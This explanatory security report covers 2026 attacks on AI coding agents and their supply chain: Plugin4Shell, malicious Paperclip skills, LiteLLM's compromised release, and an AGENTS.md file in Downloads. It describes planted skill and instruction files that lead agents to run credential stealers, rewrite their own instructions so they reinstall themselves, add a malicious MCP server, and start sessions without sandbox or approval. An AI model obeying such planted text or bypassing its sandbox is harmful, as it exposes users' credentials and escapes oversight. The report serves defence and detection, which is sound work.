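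The main defence for AI agents against a plugin changing after approval is to pin it to one commit. On 17 September 2026, the security company Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this defence in four widely used coding agents.

### A pin without a check

A commit's hash changes whenever a file does, so an agent that respects a pin to a reviewed commit should install the reviewed files or nothing, even if an attacker has since taken over the repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for the command-line version of its Copilot agent describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository.

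The agents requested the pinned commit from the repository but never checked that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, explains that whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent then installed that code and reported that it had installed the pinned commit. The hash itself was sound, and the agents would have detected the difference if they had used it to check the code they received. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says the fix is one line of code that identifies the commit on disk and stops unless it matches the pin.

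Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all lacked this check. Gemini CLI fetched plugins slightly differently, so targeting it required a second variant of the attack.

An attacker must first control a plugin's repository. The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner. The attack can succeed even if the marketplace is honest and reviews plugins carefully, and the victim has followed every recommendation. Like any plugin, the substituted code runs with the permissions of the developer who installed it.

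AIR's headline is "millions of agents affected", but the main variant did not work on plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR says GitHub is effectively the only supported host that rejects the kind of repository set-up the variant requires. Plugins on GitHub could therefore be substituted only in Gemini CLI, while the other three agents were exposed through plugins on other hosts. Rudneva, in *Agent Skill Marketplace Vulnerable to Supply Chain Attacks*, describes GitHub as the primary home of agent skills. If the same is true of plugins, the main variant could not have affected most of them.

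### Two agents with a fix and two without

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. On 27 September Digital Matters compared the researchers' account with the companies' own pages. The table combines the two.

| Agent | Fixed version | Date | Who confirmed the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic, to the researchers on 17 June |
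| Codex | 0.146.0 | Researchers verified the fix on 12 August | OpenAI's changelog and the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No fix found by 27 September | The researchers; Digital Matters found no changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | 4 August | Google, to the researchers |

Claude Code users who updated over the summer were safe from the flaw three months before it became public. But the release notes for version 2.1.179 cover dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, among other changes, and do not mention the pin, so anyone who relied on them to decide when to update had no reason to hurry. OpenAI's changelog for Codex does list the new check.

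By 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, according to a report in The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. Many companies find outdated software by matching installed versions against CVE entries. Because this flaw had no entry, an old copy of Claude Code or Codex could stay in use without a warning.

Copilot deserves the closest attention because Trent (2026), who reviewed the case on 26 October in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, mentions no fix for it after the September disclosure. Until Microsoft, which owns GitHub, releases a fix, Copilot users can avoid the main variant by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

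Gemini CLI will not get a fix. Google moved its consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June and is retiring Gemini CLI for most users. Anyone who still runs it will stay vulnerable, even if their plugins are hosted on GitHub. They can only protect themselves by moving to another agent or removing plugins whose repositories they do not control.

### When the victim has to click

AIR calls Plugin4Shell a zero-click flaw, meaning that the attack requires no action from the victim. This is true only for developers who already have the plugin and have automatic updates on, because their agent fetches the substituted code by itself (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). With automatic updates off, the developer has to install or update the plugin for the attack to work.

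Claude Code turns automatic plugin updates off by default for third-party marketplaces, so Trent's claim that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default is too broad for Claude Code. A developer who used such a marketplace and kept that default would not have had an installed plugin silently replaced, but could still have received the changed version through a fresh installation.

AIR's researchers built working demonstrations of Plugin4Shell in May. No real attack is publicly known. Trent's review covers several real intrusions through coding agents, but for Plugin4Shell it describes only these demonstrations. A victim might not notice an attack, because the agent would report the correct commit. Someone who suspects a substitution has to compare the plugin's files on disk with the reviewed commit.

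### The Postmark impostor

Criminals were exploiting approved add-ons by simpler means well before Plugin4Shell. In 2025 someone published an npm package that posed as the MCP server of Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. The early versions sent users' mail as expected. In September an update began secretly sending a copy of every message to the package's author.

This was a real attack, and security writers usually count it as the first malicious MCP server found in use. The author did not have to break into anything, because users had connected the server to their agents to send mail. Every message still reached its proper recipient, so neither the user nor the agent saw a failure that might have led them to look at the code.

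A user who had pinned an early version would have kept harmless code. Reviewing that code would not have exposed the fraud, because it contained nothing harmful yet. The warning sign was that the publisher had no connection with Postmark.

### Skills that stayed clean for six days

In July 2026 an attacker used the same patient approach on a much larger scale. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. On 2 July the account's owner registered a look-alike web address for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's entire source code, including its skills, into a look-alike organisation on GitHub.

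By 5 July the skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the company Vercel, and one of them showed 2,264 installations. The skill files were identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing to object to.

The next day the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program. On 11 July a new setup guide appeared in seven places among the skills. It described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and told the agent to run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, this program checked 127 locations for data including SSH keys, cloud credentials, registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker. Because the program came from the server during installation, the attacker could alter it without changing the skill.

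The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip was missing, and several skills referred to one another. Developers of legitimate skills also split them across files so that the model reads only what it needs. In this case, the split meant a person could read a skill's first file without seeing the dangerous command.

By 2 August, this family of skills had a combined total of more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs stresses that skills.sh counts installations, not people, and that the total adds together skills from one repository. Individual skills had nearly 300,000 installations each, so if most users installed the whole family together, the number of separate installations was closer to 300,000. Some of these dated from before 11 July and delivered clean files. Others may have been fake, since 2,264 installations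 is a lot for a three-day-old copy by an unknown publisher. A machine lost credentials only if an agent followed the setup guide or someone ran the altered program, and nobody knows how often that happened.

The attacker also uploaded two Python packages with a similar credential stealer to PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills, by contrast, lasted three weeks and spent much of July on the registry's list of trending skills.

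Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but copies remained on the machines of people who had installed them. Users must delete those copies by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One skill in Zenity's research contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill after a deletion. Zenity sells security products for agents, as The Next Web points out, but its dated record of changes to the repository is strong evidence, and Vercel and GitHub acted on it. Zenity Labs advises replacing all accessible credentials unless the owner can rule out that the malicious code ran.

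### A scan that describes an earlier version

In May 2026, two months before the Paperclip campaign, Orca Security showed that a skill could be changed after passing a prominent skills marketplace's checks. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed and again when it reached a certain popularity. Orca's researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for the scan, and then added harmful instructions to the repository. The marketplace continued to display the clean scan result.

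They also raised the skill's install count to several thousand with fake requests, which the marketplace accepted without a login. Real users then installed the altered skill while its page still showed the earlier verdict. The marketplace flagged it only after it had spread widely.

Existing users were no safer, because the marketplace's update command refreshed every installed skill at once. Users could not update skills individually, see what had changed or keep a skill at a fixed version. Regular updating, normally good practice, therefore installed whatever each publisher had most recently written.

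The skills in Orca's research reported the network address and name of each computer that ran them, and the log included real users' machines. In a similar experiment, AIR built a fake skill for designing web pages, placed it in a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It collected only the user's email address.

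AIR's skill passed every scanner the company tried. It also benefited from the reputation of the marketplace's repository, which held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Users had given those stars before the fake skill was added. A star count, like an old scan, can reflect a repository's earlier contents rather than its current ones.

### Repositories that change hands

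Someone who takes over the repository of an established skill gets its users at once, whereas the Paperclip attacker had to build a look-alike and wait for users. Rudneva explains that Skills.sh and similar marketplaces list a skill's GitHub address but do not host its files. If another person gains control of that address, the listing and its reputation stay in place. A stranger can gain control by registering the account's old name after the maintainer renames or abandons the account.

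In research it called SkillJacking, AIR reports that it hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. This too was research, not an attack, and the number of agents is the company's own. Independent evidence shows the problem on a smaller scale, with 121 listed skills depending on seven abandoned repositories that were open to takeover. One of those skills had more than 1,000 installations.

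A working pin protects users after a repository takeover because no new code the attacker publishes will have the approved commit's hash. Marketplaces relied on pinning for this protection, so the missing check in the agents was serious. It allowed an attacker who had taken over a repository to use Plugin4Shell to bypass the one safeguard meant to block the new code.

However, the combination was less dangerous than the two sets of figures might suggest, and the 134,000 agents should not be counted as potential victims of Plugin4Shell. Most of these skills were on GitHub, where the main variant of Plugin4Shell does not work. An agent that installs skills without a pin is also exposed to an ordinary takeover, which requires no further flaw.

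### Air Security's two claims

AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, and it says in its write-up that companies using them were not affected by Plugin4Shell. This is a reason to look closely at AIR's broader claims, but not to doubt its technical findings, since Anthropic confirmed its fix and OpenAI published one.

Supply chain attacks had reached AI agents before Plugin4Shell. The Postmark impostor came through npm in 2025, and ClawHavoc came through ClawHub in early 2026. AIR nevertheless calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", because earlier research had targeted the model or the agent, whereas this flaw affects the distribution of add-ons. That claim is wrong on any ordinary reading. AIR's own SkillJacking research, which the same write-up recounts, was also about distribution.

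Limiting the claim to vulnerabilities, not attacks, would exclude the Postmark package and the ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious uploads that did not depend on a programming error like the one in Plugin4Shell. The claim would still overlook the errors of that sort that Orca had described in May, including an install counter that anyone could inflate and a scan that missed later changes. AIR could reasonably claim that Plugin4Shell was the first published flaw to defeat commit pins in all four of these agents.

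The second claim is that a marketplace "cannot fully close this". AIR argues that the agent resolves the pin, so only a change to the agent can make the pin reliable. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. (The argument also sits badly with the first claim, since it places the error in the agent after all.)

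AIR is right about marketplaces that link to other people's repositories. Such a marketplace can review the correct commit and record the correct hash, but it cannot control what the agent does with them. The large public marketplaces mostly work this way, so their users needed an updated agent.

But a marketplace can also serve its own copies. Plugin4Shell works only for someone who controls the repository from which the agent downloads. If a company copies the reviewed files into its own repository and lists that address, the original author can no longer substitute anything. The company should copy only the reviewed files, because a complete mirror of the author's repository could include the attacker's changes. Claude Code's catalogues also accept zip files, which avoid the faulty step.

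AIR's statement that companies using its marketplace and filter were unaffected also suggests that a safeguard outside the agent can prevent the attack. If this is true, the phrase "a flaw no marketplace can fix" in the summary of AIR's write-up is too strong.

Serving copies means that somebody has to review and copy every new version, including urgent security fixes, while users wait. A large company may accept the delay for a few dozen plugins. This would be much harder for a public marketplace with thousands of plugins, and for its users the practical remedy is still an agent that checks what it has downloaded.

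## From a leaked agent platform key to a malicious LiteLLM release

Comparing a download with the published release can detect a substitution, but not a malicious release from the publisher itself. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing a credential stealer. The intruder had first entered an agent platform's management interface using a key that LiteLLM had exposed nearly five months earlier.

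LiteLLM's explanation changed during the investigation. Its staff first believed that the intruder had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment that was open to the internet. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), still gives that version. Jensen and Wang replaced it with the account they published later on 23 October, in which they warn that some of the company's earlier updates were wrong or incomplete.

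### A key that staff noticed but did not revoke

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository called lite-harness. The file contained the master key to the company's deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool for running and coordinating agents. The platform is separate from the LiteLLM gateway and has its own master key.

No check stopped the file before it became public. LiteLLM's staff noticed quickly and used a force push to remove the commit from the branch's history. They also recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but never revoked the master key.

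A force push doesn't reliably erase the commit it overwrites. Jensen and Wang link to the leaked file by the hash of the overwritten commit, so it was apparently still readable in October. Anyone could also have copied the key before the staff noticed. Only revoking the key would have made it useless, and evidently nobody tested whether it still worked. Cline had made a similar mistake in February, when its staff deleted the wrong npm token.

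Publishing a key by accident is common. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported 2,539 credentials in public settings files for Claude Code, though this figure does not show how many projects had made the mistake. The name and folder of LiteLLM's leaked file identify it as a similar settings file for OpenCode, another coding agent. Such files often sit in the project folder beside the code, so a developer who commits the whole folder publishes the settings too.

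### An owner's token in an experimental tool

LiteLLM had built the Agent Platform so that agents running on its own servers could open pull requests on GitHub. Jensen and Wang call it an experimental project, but the day before the leak, Dholakia and Jaffer had presented it in *May Townhall Updates* as the company's "biggest bet yet". The new tool had much more access than it needed.

The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. The usual precaution is to use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and give it access only to the repositories the agents work on. LiteLLM instead configured the platform with an OAuth token from GitHub's command-line tool. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope.

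On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the intruder used the master key to enter the platform and extract this token. From then on, the intruder had owner access to all the company's repositories.

Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub issues a command-line token after the user completes the second login step, and anyone who copies the token can skip that step. GitHub's website also requires users to prove their identity again before certain sensitive changes to a repository or organisation, but according to Jensen and Wang, this check does not apply to command-line tokens.

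### Two engineers' tokens

The intruder next targeted the secrets available to LiteLLM's automated build jobs. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates this step to 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on 10 October. The intruder created temporary branches in two repositories and added workflows that sent the secrets to an outside address. Minutes later, they deleted the records of both runs.

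The stolen credentials included command-line tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had stored these long-lived personal tokens where a workflow on a newly created branch could read them. Releasing secrets only to workflows on protected branches would have been safer, though an owner could have changed that setting too.

The intruder also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys to model providers. Such keys can be used or sold immediately, so the intruder may have wanted them for that reason, and not just to reach the release pipeline.

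The malicious release came eleven days after the theft of these tokens, and LiteLLM seems to have noticed nothing in that time. Deleting the run records and using real employees' accounts, whose activity looked normal, helped the intruder go unnoticed.

### Changing the release pipeline

LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository from the gateway's code. The workflow fetches the source code, builds the packages, signs the container images and publishes everything. To bypass the main repository's reviewers, the intruder only had to make the workflow fetch the code from somewhere else.

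The intruder's change pointed the workflow at "Berri-AI/litellm", a look-alike of the real "BerriAI/litellm" with an added hyphen. The intruder first proposed it in the normal way but could not get approval, because LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes to the release repository. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the intruder used the owner's token to override the branch protection and pushed the change directly.

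Publishing a release normally also required an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the approval requirement so that it could publish releases and backported fixes more often. Any engineer could now approve a release that another engineer had started. The intruder had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

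The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. They think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit log. If the rule had still required the office device, the intruder would have had to change one more setting, which somebody might have noticed.

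The remaining controls were weak because they were all GitHub settings that an owner could change. Branch protection, restricted approvals and the two-person rule limit ordinary members, but an owner needs to be able to change them when, for example, an engineer leaves. On the evening of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to "compromise multiple independent security controls". The later account shows that the controls were not independent, since one stolen token could switch them off. An independent control would have been one that an owner's GitHub token could not alter, such as a separate approval at the package registry.

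### A malicious release with valid signatures

The altered Cline release stood out because it lacked the usual provenance attestation and came from a person's account. LiteLLM 1.107.0 had neither of these warning signs, because the official workflow had produced it. The signature on its container image was valid and correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had built the image, but the pipeline had used the intruder's source code.

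Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the PyPI source archive with the project's GitHub history, which exposed the change. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit that listed its version as 1.108.0. The archive instead matched a later commit, except for five edited files.

Four of those edits were harmless and also appear in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line to the build settings, telling the packaging tool to include an extra folder. The intruder had left the folder out of the source archive, so this line was the only visible trace there. No public commit in the real repository contains the line or the folder.

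After a compromise in March, LiteLLM had made the same kind of comparison by hand, checking 20 earlier versions against their commits. If the comparison had run automatically before each release, it would probably have caught version 1.107.0. The check would need to allow small differences from the repository, because LiteLLM's legitimate releases have them too.

### What version 1.107.0 stole and installed

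All seven ready-built packages, for Linux, macOS and Windows, contained the malware. Each placed three files in the folder where Python keeps installed packages, and Python loads two of them whenever it starts. The malware therefore ran with every Python program in that installation, including programs that never used LiteLLM.

One of these files started the credential stealer. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, build system secrets, AI tool tokens, passwords saved in browsers and the model provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists environment variables and credentials for Docker and Kubernetes, which run programs in containers. On a cloud server, the stealer also requested the credentials of the server's role from the cloud's metadata service. A company that kept all cloud keys out of its files could therefore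 still have cloud credentials stolen.

The stealer encrypted what it had found and sent it to a web address ending in "litellm.dev", which resembled one of the company's own.

The second file was a back door. It started a background process that, every hour, read a server address from a file on GitHub, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran whatever code it found on that server. The intruder could switch servers by editing that file, and a connection to GitHub looks normal on a developer's machine.

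Because of the back door, new credentials put on an infected machine could be stolen within the hour, so the owner must clean the machine first. According to the Korean summary of LiteLLM's advice, users should delete the malicious files before reinstalling a safe version, 1.106.2, with pip, Python's package installer. Pip is a Python program, so running it earlier would start the malware again. Users should then replace every secret the machine could reach. If the back door downloaded further code, the machine may contain other malware, and rebuilding it is safer than deleting the three files.

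### How long the release was available

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC (4:39 a.m. in California) and was available there for one hour and 44 minutes, until PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The container images appeared on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry at 11:46, and the last were removed at 14:20, two hours and 34 minutes later. Removing the images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

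Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after the PyPI release. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and got the package frozen about 25 minutes later. If somebody had been awake to act on Machluf's report, the exposure on PyPI might have been half as long.

The PyPI release reached people who installed or updated LiteLLM during the window without pinning the version. For container users, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image, as did the tag for version 1.107.0. A server set to fetch "main-stable" at each restart could therefore have received the malware without its owner choosing to update. Customers who used LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

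No reliable count of the victims exists. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, observed on 31 October that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the release. The March compromise allows a very rough estimate. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that the developer Daniel Hnyk used PyPI's records to count 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 46 minutes they were available. At the same rate, version 1.107.0 would have had about 106,000 downloads from PyPI. The rate may have changed considerably by October, since LiteLLM had more releases to install and some users had probably started pinning versions after March. As with Cline, there would be fewer affected machines than downloads. The estimate also excludes the container images.

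### The March compromise through Trivy

The first attack on LiteLLM's releases, on 24 March 2026, began with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process.

Akamai (2026) reports that the group TeamPCP attacked Trivy on 19 March with an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured GitHub workflow. According to Datadog Security Labs, the wider campaign passed through npm, the internal GitHub of Trivy's maker Aqua Security, and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. The campaign hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after it hit LiteLLM.

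Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the attackers move from Trivy to LiteLLM. The build process did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it picked up the altered one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. And those secrets included long-lived credentials for PyPI and the container registries, stored as environment variables. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx also traces the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

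The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build process. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, a technique the October intruder reused. Both versions sent stolen credentials to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. The source code on GitHub was clean, so reading all of it would not have revealed the attack, as in October.

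LiteLLM estimates that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, slightly less than Hnyk's figure of 46. The company's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI. This protected many of the servers that hold a whole organisation's provider keys. In October the official images contained the malware, so an infected machine was more likely to be a gateway.

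Many people who received the March versions had probably never chosen to install LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Anyone who installed one of those packages during the window could have received the malware.

### Why the March hardening did not prevent October

After the malicious release, LiteLLM replaced the exposed credentials, stopped publishing until it had better controls, and hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a redesigned pipeline. The table lists the main changes alongside the events that Jensen and Wang describe.

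| Change after March | What it protects against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments for tests, scans and releases | A compromised tool that reads release credentials | The intruder entered with an owner's token and needed no compromised tool |
| Separate release repository | An intruder in the main repository who tries to publish | Its approval rules held until the intruder disabled them as owner |
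| Trusted publishing on PyPI | Theft of a long-lived PyPI token | The official workflow published the release, so no stolen PyPI token was necessary |
| Signed container images | Images that someone built outside the pipeline | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Release tags that cannot change | Replacement of an image already published | The intruder published a new version |
| Removal of about 6,000 old branches | Abuse of forgotten branches | The intruder created new ones |

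Most of these changes protect the path between the release pipeline and the user, where the attackers entered in March. They are effective only if whoever controls the pipeline is acting for LiteLLM. In October the intruder controlled the pipeline, so every later safeguard protected the intruder's release as it would a genuine one.

LiteLLM had also applied one lesson from March too narrowly, removing the long-lived PyPI credentials but leaving engineers' personal GitHub tokens where build jobs could access them. Anyone with those tokens could start and approve a release, so for a few days in October they were almost as valuable as the PyPI credentials had been.

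On 30 October, LiteLLM returned to the failure of the March hardening in a post called *What we are changing after October 21*. Jensen and Wang had already given the two main parts of the company's explanation. They call the incident a "strong illustration" of the risk of not replacing a key that may have leaked, and they concede that an owner's token could have removed the approval rule in any case. The March work covered how LiteLLM built and published its software, but both of these failures were in an agent platform that LiteLLM opened for public preview only in May.

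The owner's token was the more serious of the two. Revoking the master key would have stopped this intruder, but a key can leak in many ways and its owner may never find out. If the platform had held a token that could only open pull requests, an intruder with the master key could still have proposed bad changes, but LiteLLM's engineers would have had a chance to reject them.

### What LiteLLM has changed since

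LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure the intruder had not touched. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including those it had no reason to think the intruder had reached. This corrected a mistake made in May, when revoking keys one by one had let staff miss the most important one.

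On 2 November the company announced a slower release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. The company had relaxed its approval rule out of haste, so the slower schedule may make such exceptions less tempting. Users who follow the stable version will also have fewer updates to install, and so fewer chances to receive a bad one.

Two other measures mainly address flaws in the gateway rather than how LiteLLM publishes it. Since 12 November LiteLLM has had a private registry where it distributes fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before making the fixes and advisories public. Its reason is that attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a vulnerability from a published patch. Users without access to the registry wait longer for those fixes and remain exposed if an attacker finds the flaw independently. LiteLLM also had its code reviewed by Trail of Bits, the company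 that had audited OpenClaw, and on 23 November it promised fixes over the following three to four weeks.

The company also changed how it signs container images. It replaced its signing key on 23 October because an intruder with access to its build secrets might have copied the old one. In mid-November it switched to keyless signing, in which the release workflow proves its identity to a certificate service each time it signs an image and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no permanent key to steal.

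Keyless signing would not have flagged version 1.107.0. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), as of December, users verify an image by checking that its signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The intruder altered that same repository in October, and someone who again gained an owner's rights and redirected the workflow could still produce an image that passes the check.

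## Detecting a planted agent or a stolen credential

LiteLLM 1.107.0 passed a signature check, so users could recognise it as malicious only by examining the package or noticing what it did on their machines. Malicious activity is hard to notice when an agent is involved, because a program that steals credentials behaves much like an agent. Agents routinely start shells, read settings files, install packages and connect to outside servers under the user's account.

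### A trusted agent that stole passwords

*How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats* (Chandran and Kavitha) describes a theft that the security company CyberProof investigated. The victim's employer had approved a coding agent and ran it on hundreds of machines. On the affected machine, the agent could run commands without asking, and its skills folder contained a package that looked like a routine approval workflow. The package's scripts listed the running browsers, called the operating system's decryption function on the saved passwords, and read the browser's password database. Minutes later they did the same to a second browser, and the user never saw a prompt.

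The agent, the shell and Python all came from known vendors and had valid signatures. The harmful part was a script, which is only text until Python runs it, so signature checks and lists of permitted programs did not flag it. Endpoint detection software, which records what programs do on each machine, raised the alert. It had recorded calls to the decryption function, direct reads of the password files and changes to Python's memory protection, a combination typical of password theft.

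A coding agent seldom needs saved browser passwords, which made this theft relatively easy to recognise. A script that read the agent's own login file or a cloud key the agent uses every day would have looked much more like ordinary work.

### Signals from release to stolen token

Each event in the table can be a sign of an attack, but each also has an innocent cause that is usually more common.

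| Signal | Innocent cause | Log or record |
|---|---|---|
| A release published in an unusual way | A maintainer uploads an urgent fix by hand | The registry's record of the publisher and any provenance attestation |
| A new install script | The package now has to compile a component | A comparison with the previous release; a log of programs the package manager starts |
| A new background service or listening port | The developer sets up an agent or a local database | The operating system's service records; regular lists of open ports |
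| An agent's child process reads browser password files | The developer asks the agent to help move passwords to another browser | File-access auditing, together with a log of which program started which |
| A changed agent configuration | The developer adds an MCP server, or an update rewrites the settings | File-change monitoring |
| A token used from a new address | The developer travels, or a build job runs on a cloud server | The service's audit log or activity feed |

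Because the registries are public, outsiders can look for unusual releases and new install scripts before anyone installs the software. An automated comparison flagged the altered Cline release after 14 minutes, and a researcher reported LiteLLM 1.107.0 after 27 minutes. Checking only the publisher would not have caught the LiteLLM release.

The Cline release started no service and opened no port, but a log of started programs would have shown one npm installation launching another.

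Reading a file leaves fewer traces than changing it. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) explains how to record both for the files that coding agents keep on a computer. Windows can log each read as Security Event 4663, but only after an administrator turns on file auditing and marks the files to watch. On macOS, the monitoring tool osquery has a standard feed that reports changes but cannot confirm reads. A richer feed links file activity to the responsible program, but it requires a specially signed copy of osquery with access to the whole disk. Linux can also log reads, but it generates so many entries that defenders have to tune the settings carefully.

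Chandran and Kavitha describe one of their detection rules as detecting a process that reads or accesses browser passwords, but the query selects only files that a program has modified or renamed, so it would miss a script that only read the password database. Another of their rules looks for a new or changed file in an agent's skills folder, followed within seven days by browser password activity on the same machine. Requiring both events should reduce false alarms, but this rule uses the same file records and may also miss plain reads.

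The agents' own files, including their login tokens and saved sessions, also need to be monitored. Kramer finds that other programs can read these files more easily than browser passwords. Kramer's toolkit, which the security company SpecterOps publishes for authorised testers and defenders, can begin by listing which of the files exist and how large they are, without opening any. An alert on file reads would probably miss this step and trigger only when the intruder started reading the files.

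A saved session may also be the only record of why an agent did something. Chandran and Kavitha advise investigators to collect the session logs to determine whether an action came from a user's request, a malicious skill or an injected instruction. Keeping those logs is a risk, however, because they are also useful to a thief.

The best evidence of a stolen token is often in the records of the service that accepts it, because an intruder on the victim's laptop cannot delete them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer feeds of account activity that companies can add to their monitoring systems. A new network address in those records suggests that someone has copied the token and is using it elsewhere. Checking addresses will not reveal an intruder who gives orders to the agent on the victim's laptop, because those requests come from the usual address.

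### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack that could have left several of these signals. The company's monitoring software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Such blocks are routine, but this time the agent was following instructions from a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, not from a project's code or another package.

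Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents instructions about a project, and OpenAI's Codex agent reads the file when it starts work in a folder. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there.

Nobody knows how the file reached this customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page could save such a file without a click, but did not establish that the attacker had used this method. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved downloads without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first.

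Forever Security then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions and added an entry to its own settings for an MCP server that appeared to provide project tools. These settings apply to the whole computer, and Codex launches its MCP servers when it starts, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever folder the user opened. The command installed the malicious package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

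A defender could have noticed the attack when the file arrived. If a browser saved it, a log of new files would show the browser creating an AGENTS.md in Downloads, and the browser's history might identify the web page it came from. A developer might legitimately download an example AGENTS.md, but this should be rare enough to check each time.

The changed settings file would have been stronger evidence. Kramer's monitoring configuration for macOS and Linux checks the agents' folders for changes every 60 seconds. Developers add MCP servers themselves, so the defender would also need to read the command in the new entry. A command that installs an unfamiliar package every time the agent starts deserves investigation.

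The installation itself would have been harder to connect to Codex. The command went through launchctl, a macOS tool for starting background jobs, which Forever Security says kept the installation outside Codex's control. Chandran and Kavitha's rules follow a chain from the agent through a shell to Python or a similar program. If macOS's job system started the installation, that would break the chain, and the rules would probably miss the installation. Network records might not have helped either. According to OpenAI, Codex's default sandbox blocks network access for the commands it runs, so a connection from inside the sandbox would be suspicious, but an installation outside it would look like any other download from npm.

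The attacker's file also contained instructions to start a second Codex session without approval prompts or a sandbox. A log that includes the options passed to each program would show if a session was started this way. Some developers use the same option for unattended jobs, but they have little reason to use it in the Downloads folder.

Blocking the package did not necessarily end the attack, because in the tests Codex changed its settings before it installed anything. A responder who dealt only with the blocked package could have left the MCP entry in place for the next session. By 26 October, npm listed only a harmless placeholder under the package's name. It is unclear what the original package would have done on a Mac, because the command relied on a macOS tool but David describes the campaign's malware as aimed at Windows.

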